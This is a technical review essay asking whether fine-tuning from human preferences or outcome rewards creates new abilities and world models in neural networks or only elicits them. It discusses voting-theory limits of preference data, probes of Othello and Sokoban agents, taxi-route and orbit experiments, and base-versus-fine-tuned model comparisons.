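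This account suggests that a practical test for elicitation is to sample the base model many times and look for the behaviour. The line between elicitation and creation is not sharp, because the same improvement could count as either depending on the sampling budget. The one-in-a-million merge is within reach of a learner with ten million samples but not one with 10,000. Li and Liu accept that accessibility depends on the budget and offer no single way to measure it.

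The account also concerns behaviour, not the information behind it. If a car already had information about vans, training could make it act on that information. This would create a capability, in Li and Liu's terms, if the resulting merges had been out of practical reach before, but it would not create the transition model.

### What rankings leave out

A learner that could sample every behaviour would still be limited by its training signal, because a comparison records which of two outputs is better but not by how much.

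*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies this limit using a simplified picture of a language model, in which pretraining provides a fixed set of circuits, each a way of answering questions, and a router chooses which circuit to use. Fine-tuning can improve the router but cannot add circuits. Because the results assume that fine-tuning only elicits what pretraining provided, they are not evidence that it does.

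They compare fine-tuning to an election in which the questions are the voters and the circuits are the candidates. Each question ranks the circuits by how well they answer it. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF corresponds to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which this rule picks the wrong winner. The following table fills in their example with numbers:

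| Circuit | Value on question 1 | Value on question 2 | Value on question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

If the router cannot tell the questions apart, it has to use one circuit for all of them. C has the highest total value, but it comes second on every question, so A wins the election. A router that could tell them apart would use A for the first two questions and B for the third.

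Zhao and colleagues prove that every method of learning from comparisons alone has this kind of weakness. For any such method and any pretrained model, there is some measure of value by which the best reachable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of circuits. This holds even if the comparisons are error-free, unlimited and collected during training. The theorem assumes that there are far more possible questions than circuits or internal categories, so the router cannot always find the ideal circuit. Like Ross and Bagnell's bound, it describes a worst case and does not show how often real tasks come close to it.

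Inconsistent raters can provide some of the missing information. If they choose the better answer 55% of the time for one pair and 95% for another, the difference in quality is probably larger in the second pair. In the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model, these frequencies determine the sizes of the differences, so a learner with enough comparisons can find the best policy. Zhao and colleagues show that this result depends on the model's form. If the chance of choosing an answer is instead proportional to its value, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of circuits.

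Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the consistency of raters' preferences shows how important an improvement is. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so a reward model would weight the two improvements equally. Most datasets also include only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how consistent the raters would be.

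Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only comparisons can find the best reachable model for every possible set of preferences. In their example with three prompts, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two minor improvements worth 0.2 each and wins two of the three comparisons. Comparisons would be enough if training could make all three improvements at once, but they can fail when a model has to give up one improvement to get another. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of such trade-offs in a DPO run, where the loss on 27% of the validation prompts was higher than at the start even though the overall loss had fallen.

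Both papers recommend collecting some numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor and needs relatively few ratings, in proportion to the squared logarithm of the number of circuits. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay to have one answer replaced by another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than simple comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some advantage is unsurprising because the first model trained on the same kind of number it had to predict, but the result suggests that the amounts were more than noise.

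If raters compare single merges by a self-driving car, a smoother merge and an avoided crash each count as one win. Training could therefore favour a policy that makes many merges slightly smoother but causes an occasional crash. Raters could weigh smoothness against crashes themselves if they compared how two cars performed over thousands of merges, but this would take much longer.

### Why cautious strategies lose comparisons

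Zhao and colleagues argue that rankings are especially bad at rewarding robust strategies, which do fairly well on every problem but are seldom the best choice for any one of them. Their main example is backtracking, which means abandoning one line of reasoning to try another. Backtracking rescues some answers but makes others needlessly long, and the model cannot reliably tell in advance which problems need it. This makes backtracking similar to circuit C in the table.

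The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro classified the backtracking in answers by another model, DeepSeek R1, and labelled most of it as serving no purpose on the problems used. Gemini then compared two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, whether it received standard rating instructions or was simply asked which answer was better.

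This supports the claim that raters penalise backtracking when it isn't needed. But both answers in each pair were correct, so the test left out cases where only the answer with backtracking is right. In those cases, a rater who noticed the error would presumably prefer the answer with backtracking. The rater was also a language model, and people might weigh length differently.

Something similar could happen in driving. A car that leaves extra room in case a van closes the gap will look hesitant in most comparisons, because the van usually stays back. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to reward robust strategies, but this requires developers to know beforehand which strategies are good.

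### What judges take into account

The usual theory of RLHF assumes that raters compare two stretches of behaviour by the total reward earned during each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people are more likely to compare them by regret, the amount by which each falls short of the best that was possible.

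Suppose each step of a journey gives a reward of −1. One car takes two steps towards its destination and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a reward so far of −2, but the first car has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. Most people would prefer the first car. Earlier work by some of the same researchers also found that regret fitted a dataset of human preferences better than reward so far.

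Judging by regret requires the rater to look ahead. To decide whether a car was right to edge towards the line, a person has to consider how the van is likely to respond and where that would leave the car. If raters judge this way, the network fitted to their comparisons approximates the optimal advantage function rather than a reward in the usual sense. This function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available, taking into account everything that follows. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action can then behave well over the long term without looking ahead itself. In Knox and colleagues' experiments with simulated preferences in small grid worlds, this policy did better than one trained by further reinforcement learning on the learned scores.

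Preferences can therefore pass on some of the rater's world model, but only as a ranking of actions. As with the myopic car, this ranking need not include the probability that a van will brake. A car that learned the ranking might do worse if it were given a different goal, because the ranking depends on the goal the raters had in mind.

Raters who look ahead must also make assumptions about how the car will drive afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a rater who prefers it could train a less capable car to drive off the edge. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities. They also prove that, under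 simplifying assumptions, a misjudgement of size δ about one action in one situation reduces the trained policy's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the loss could be up to 100 times the misjudgement.

### Why online preference training beats offline training

Researchers call standard DPO offline and RLHF online because only in RLHF does the policy generate new responses during training. Online methods usually do better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider this surprising in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and a language model adds none by generating more text.

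Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline preference training give the same policy under idealised conditions. The most important condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules. Training must also find the exact optimum. To find out why the two approaches differ in practice, they trained language models to summarise text, using DPO as the optimiser for both so that a difference in algorithm could not explain the result. They found evidence against several explanations, including that online training just keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

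The explanation that has held up best for online training's advantage over offline training is that judging a response is often easier than producing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising good summaries from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by that rule, which excludes many policies that fit the comparisons in more complicated ways. Offline training has to search directly among all of these policies, including the complicated ones. Online training should therefore help less where judging a response is as hard as producing it.

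The same explanation might apply to driving, since raters can probably recognise a good merge more easily than they could specify the steering that produced it. But online training in a reactive environment could also teach a driving policy about transitions. When the car edges towards a van in a simulator, the simulated van driver's response can depend on information that was in neither the comparisons nor the starting policy. By contrast, when a chatbot writes without tools, the next state is always the existing text with the new word at the end, and the only feedback it receives is the reward model's score.

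### Whether judging single responses makes training short-sighted

Developers have often trained chatbots on one response at a time, even though people use them for long conversations. Knox and colleagues point out that RLHF for models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 treated each turn as a separate task, rewarding the response based on the conversation so far and giving no weight to later turns. This setup resembles that of the myopic agents in Richens and colleagues' second theorem, which do not need a model of transition probabilities.

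Together, the two papers suggest, though neither proves, that this kind of training does not require a chatbot to contain a model of how users respond. The inference is strongest when a response counts as one action and raters judge it without considering what comes next, because a policy could then earn the highest score without predicting the user's reply. The chatbot might still predict replies well because of its pretraining. The inference is weaker if raters judge by regret, since they might prefer a clarifying question that leads to a better answer on the next turn.

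Long responses weaken it further. Swamy and colleagues treat each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate action, so a proof of 2,000 tokens involves 2,000 decisions and a single judgement at the end. A poor early choice of method can ruin the whole proof, so training favours choices that work out many steps later. But the effect of each action is still trivial to predict, because it only adds a token to the text. A model that writes good proofs must in some sense predict where an argument is leading, but it doesn't need to represent how anything outside the text responds to its actions.

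The inference largely fails for multi-step tool use. A coding agent may run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again before anyone judges the result. By then the environment has responded to several of its actions, even if the dataset records the whole attempt as one response. The same is true of a car whose raters watch complete merges, because the van has reacted before they choose. Developers could train either system on single comparisons without making its goals myopic.

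## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

Researchers know the exact rules of a board game or a simulated solar system, so they can compare those rules with what they find in a network. It is hard to check whether a driving policy contains a good approximation to the transition probabilities of motorway traffic, because nobody knows the true values.

One kind of test uses a network's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. Researchers train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from these activations, such as whether a square on a board is empty. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information. The network might still not use it, so the researchers then alter the activations until the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

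Researchers can also test a network by changing the conditions and checking its outputs, without examining its activations. If a network gives good driving directions because it contains a map, its directions should still be good after the driver takes a wrong turn.

### Tracking a board from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

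Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given no board or rules and was trained only to predict the next move. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

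The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe made from a small nonlinear network was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, and about 26% of the time when applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers altered its activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared Othello-GPT's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which Othello-GPT could not have learned about from similar games.

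A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it might be working out the board from simpler information about the moves, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour, and a linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. They also changed the network's predictions by adding a single vector to its activations, with 0.10 errors per position.

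Later work strengthened the result. A probe could score fairly well by detecting only who had played on each square, without tracking changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline in which discs never change colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled boards.

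These results count against LeCun's claim that language models only mimic their training data, at least for a world this small. But they concern a state representation, not a transition model. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes the difference explicit by defining each variant of the game by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for updating the board (the transition model).

There is some direct evidence that Othello-GPT contains information about the update rule. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which discs had just changed colour. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not changed. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that traced part of the mechanism to a neuron that updates the colours of a line of discs in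 the network's representation when a move traps them. This transition information concerns moves that have already happened, and none of these experiments shows the network looking ahead.

The network also does not always rely on its internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates this board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves reached 7.1% by move 58. The earlier figure of 0.01% is lower because it counts only the top prediction.

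*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests that an Othello network learns to represent the board partly because this helps it predict later moves. The study compares an ordinary network with a "myopic" one, whose training adjusts the computation at each move only to improve the prediction at that move. The myopic network represented the board much worse. It also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, so its weaker board representation could result from poor training in general.

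### Valid routes without a coherent map

A network can almost always make legal predictions without any information about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

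They studied a more realistic case, taxi journeys in Manhattan. From the start and end points of real rides, they generated routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "east" and "north". One network was trained on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, as traffic might cause, and a third on random wandering. Each network then had to give directions between pairs of points that were not in its training data.

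All three did this well. At least 96% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with another legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

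| Training routes | Intersection read correctly by probe | No detours | Detour at 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with random changes | 92% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first two networks had learned little about how to recover from a wrong turn, because efficient routes contain few wrong turns. This is the covariate shift that affects imitation learning. The third network's advantage seems to have come more from the variety of its routes than from their number. It was the same size as the second network and learned from about three times as many routes, but the second coped with detours no better than the first despite learning from about ten times as many routes.

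Even the third network did not contain a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the legal ways to continue are identical. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks treated these continuations as identical. The third network scored 50%, and the other two scored 10% or less. When the researchers tried to draw a map from the third network's directions, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors could not explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

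The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests and could cope with unexpected moves, whereas the version trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves. The championship games were less varied, but there were also far fewer of them, about 140,000 against 20 million, so either or both of these differences could explain the failure.

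The taxi results suggest that a car that has learned from good human drivers might have poor information about what happens after an unusual action, even if a probe can read its position on the road accurately and its ordinary journeys go well.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Some of the same researchers then asked whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. This matters because fine-tuning can elicit a world model only if further training can make use of it.

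Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is an exact match). The simulator used Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a little further training should have enabled it to predict the forces.

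The researchers fine-tuned the model on a sample of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass but not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

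A network can predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve of its orbit, without learning about forces, much as Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The result therefore does not show that the network lacked something its original task required. The training data also contained no actions. If something had occasionally pushed the planets off course, continuing the old curve would have failed, and learning about forces would have been more useful for prediction.

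*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, as if it were a word. The network started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its symbols had an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to recover a law that depends on them.

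Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. The network learned to fit ellipses when it had a long record of past positions, but it learned to represent Newtonian forces when they restricted it to the most recent ones. The same kind of network can learn either a description of the path or the forces behind it, and accurate prediction alone is not enough to determine which it has learned.

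Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Othello networks on small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, so two lists of moves that led to the same board should have received the same answer. The pretrained transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, gave matching answers for 70% of such pairs and an untrained one for 71%, so pretraining had not helped. Pretraining did help some other types of network, and those that did better on this test also learned other tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which colour had more discs.

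When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is less at odds with the probe results than it seems, because a probe that is right about 99% of squares would, if its errors were independent, get at least one of the 64 squares wrong on nearly half of all boards.

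The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the elicitation view. Pretraining may leave information in a network that a probe can detect, but a small amount of fine-tuning does not necessarily produce behaviour that relies on it.

### Plans learned from reward

Representing the consequences of actions is more useful to a network that learns by acting. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. The researchers did not give the agent a transition model or a search procedure, or train it to predict what would happen next.

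Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for signs of all three.

To find the plans, they trained linear probes on the part of the agent's memory that corresponds to each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and which way the box would go. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve a puzzle on its own, and performed far better than a similar probe given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths that led the boxes to the targets.

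The agent also revised these plans. In some puzzles it began with a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route was impossible. In others it changed which box would go to which target. It seemed to build its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps, the plans they read from its memory became steadily better at predicting its later actions. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from examples like these, so it is less conclusive than the evidence that it forms them.

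Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent's plans affected its actions, using puzzles with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally chose the short one. They altered its memory to mark the short route as one it would never take and the first step of the long route as part of its plan. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent then walked the long way in 90–99% of cases, compared with 28–34% when they added random vectors of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56–81% of cases, against 4–32% for random vectors.

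The agent's plans include predictions of how its actions will move the boxes, which is some of the information in a transition model. The probes do not show that it could predict the result of every action in every position, which a sufficiently general agent could do according to the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The agent's design may also have helped it plan, because its memory has the same layout as the grid and it performs three rounds of computation before every move, which suits a gradual search. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

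The Sokoban result matters to the dispute over fine-tuning because it shows that planning can arise from a reward and practice alone. But the reward came from the game, not from people's preferences.

### A backflip learned from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents that practised in a simulator. The agents began with random behaviour. People watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip. The agents learned from these choices through a reward model, as in RLHF for chatbots. People continued to judge the agents' new behaviour as they improved during training.

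In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers chose the task because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to reward with a formula.

In another experiment, an agent playing the Atari racing game Enduro learned to keep its car level with other cars instead of overtaking them. Training took about 1,300 human comparisons between clips and 4 million frames of play. The clips people watched add up to a little over an hour of video, whereas 4 million frames are at least 18 hours of play at normal speed. The agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

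Each comparison supplies roughly one bit of information, so the robot received about 900 bits from people. That is far too few to specify the forces its joints should apply at every moment of a flip, so it had to learn those forces by trying movements in the simulator. The comparisons determined which results were worth repeating. Each clip also showed the raters what happened after the robot acted.

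This is strong evidence that training on preferences can create behaviour and not just elicit it. The agents had no pretraining, and no penalty kept them close to a reference model. The researchers also blacked out the score in the Atari games so the agents could not learn the goal from it. With 700 comparisons, agents on eight standard robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward.

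Collecting new comparisons throughout training was important. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons did not cover. This is covariate shift for the reward model rather than the policy.

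Christiano and colleagues did not look for a world model inside their agents, and neither of the new skills clearly requires one. The Enduro car could have stayed level with its neighbour by speeding up when it was behind and slowing down when it was ahead, without predicting how either car would move. The robot could have performed its flip by reacting at each moment to the current position and speed of its joints. Theorems about agents with many goals do not apply to these agents, because each had a single fixed goal.

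The methods that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent could help settle the question. A probe might reveal whether the Enduro agent represents where a neighbouring car will be a second later, and altering that representation would show whether the agent's steering depends on it. Preference training could plausibly produce planning if a task demanded it. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning without an explicit transition model, as with the Sokoban agent, and the algorithm works the same way whether its reward comes from a game or from a model of human choices. An agent that learned Sokoban from people's comparisons might therefore form plans too, provided the comparisons rewarded progress on hard puzzles and the agent had enough practice.

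## Language models before and after fine-tuning

The simulated robots and Atari players that learned from human comparisons began with random behaviour, so their skills had to come from training. Chatbot fine-tuning, however, starts with a base model that can already continue almost any text. To find out what fine-tuning adds, researchers give the same tests to a base model and its fine-tuned version. They have often measured how well each model predicts text or people's choices when studying preference tuning, and have mostly counted the problems each model can solve when studying outcome rewards.

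### Predicting text after preference tuning

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions adapted by RLHF. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than the base models on all nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent BBC news and conversations with chat assistants. The result for conversations is the most surprising, because conversations resemble what RLHF trains a model to produce.

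Overconfidence could explain part of the difference, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to the word that comes next, even if it ranks that word second. Li and colleagues therefore ran another test that ignored the probabilities and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. The test used story passages in which the final word has to be predicted from the whole passage. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters placed an average of 7.6 wrong words above the right one before RLHF and 10.0 after it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 6.2 to 8.6, although its top-ranked word was right almost as often as before (66% of the time, compared with 68%).

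The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on the same collections of text, and the RLHF models still predicted that text worse. A little extra training therefore does not fully reverse their loss of predictive ability, though longer training might have.

Li and colleagues call the lost ability "world modeling", by which they mean predicting what comes next in any document. This is much broader than a transition model. Predicting a Wikipedia article depends mostly on facts and style, and the article does not respond to anyone's actions. Other texts, such as negotiation transcripts, record actions and their results. A rise in average perplexity doesn't show whether a model has become worse at predicting those results.

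### Making the future easier to predict

Li and colleagues propose that RLHF models get worse at predicting other people's text because they have learned to write text whose continuation they can predict. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so it cannot predict exactly what it will write later. This makes a long answer hard to plan, since any opening might lead to a continuation that doesn't fit it. A model can reduce the problem by narrowing its choices so that most openings lead to the same few continuations.

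An RLHF model's own text does become very predictable. When the model continued something it had written, its top choice for the next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's answers. When they asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the answers shared several long phrases in the same order. The base model's answers had no such shared sequence, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling so that both models used a similar variety of short phrases.

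Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the RLHF model's own text than for the base model's, which the researchers take as a sign that RLHF models think ahead. But the RLHF model's text is easier to predict, so a probe could succeed without finding a plan. In the Sokoban study, researchers altered the plans they had found and the agent's route changed. Li and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their evidence for planning is weaker.

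Li and colleagues also argue that a network of fixed size cannot avoid some trade-off between acting and predicting, because an agent benefits from limiting uncertainty about its own future actions, whereas a predictor must represent all the uncertainty in other people's text. The point about agents is convincing, and it fits the finding of *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) that fine-tuned models do worse in games that reward unpredictable play. The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable is less convincing, because a network could in principle narrow its choices when it answers a user and still predict a stranger's essay accurately. Li and colleagues suggest using two models, so that the base model simulates what might happen and the fine-tuned model decides what to do. This resembles LeCun's proposal to plan with a predictive model, although here the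 predictions would be text.

### Predicting how people respond

When a model negotiates with a person, that person is part of its environment. The conversation so far is the state, an offer is an action, and the person's reply determines the next state. A model that can predict the reply therefore has part of a transition model in the strict sense.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this kind of prediction on 120 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models had typically gone through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF or DPO. In one of the games, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other accepts or rejects each proposal. Each model read the rules and the conversation up to a human player's decision. The researchers compared the probabilities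 the model gave to "accept" and "reject" with what the person did.

Across four kinds of multi-round game, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices than the fine-tuned model's did in 213 of 235 comparisons. Prompt format does not explain the difference, because base models still predicted better about five times as often as fine-tuned models when both received plain text, and also when both received the chat format, which the base models had never trained on.

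The result reversed in simpler situations. Fine-tuned models won about four times as often in single-round games and twice as often when people chose between lotteries. They also did better in the opening round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts a model's predictions towards what people ought to do, either according to game theory or because others would approve. Such predictions work for one-off choices, but less well in longer games, where people retaliate, build reputations and return favours.

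These counts show which model did better, but not by how much. The study also doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it. It didn't test how well the models played either, and a fine-tuned model could negotiate better than its base model while predicting people worse.

Newer models show a similar effect. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, including one in which participants judged whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were real English words. Base versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 predicted the responses better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned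 to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These differences are small but growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Fine-tuned models give less varied answers than people do, but this can't fully explain their worse predictions. Less variety could make their probabilities worse without changing their best guesses, and Binz and colleagues found that the models' best guesses were also less accurate.

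They also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's responses in an earlier and smaller collection of experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted responses 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did. Further training therefore need not damage this kind of prediction, and its effect depends on the training signal. Centaur learned from what people did, while preference tuning teaches a model what people like to read. Learning to imitate people also teaches a model how another agent's environment responds, if those people are part of that environment. For example, a network that had learned to imitate van drivers could supply part of the transition model that a merging car needs.

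### Outcome rewards and pass@k

To test whether outcome rewards create abilities or only elicit them, researchers give each model many attempts at every problem. They then measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

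| Attempts (k) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 92% | 13% | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the seventh. This is called a crossover.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. The mathematics experiments used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and versions trained directly on outcome rewards without preference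 tuning in between. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

The trained models also solved few problems that the base models could not. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, one trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model did not. Some correct answers in mathematics could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the working for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had given at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it solved.

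They also followed one Qwen2.5 model through training on problems from Omni-MATH, another mathematics benchmark:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

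First-attempt accuracy on new problems barely improved after step 150, while coverage at 256 attempts kept falling. But on another benchmark, MATH500, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested had slightly higher coverage than the base model at 256 attempts.

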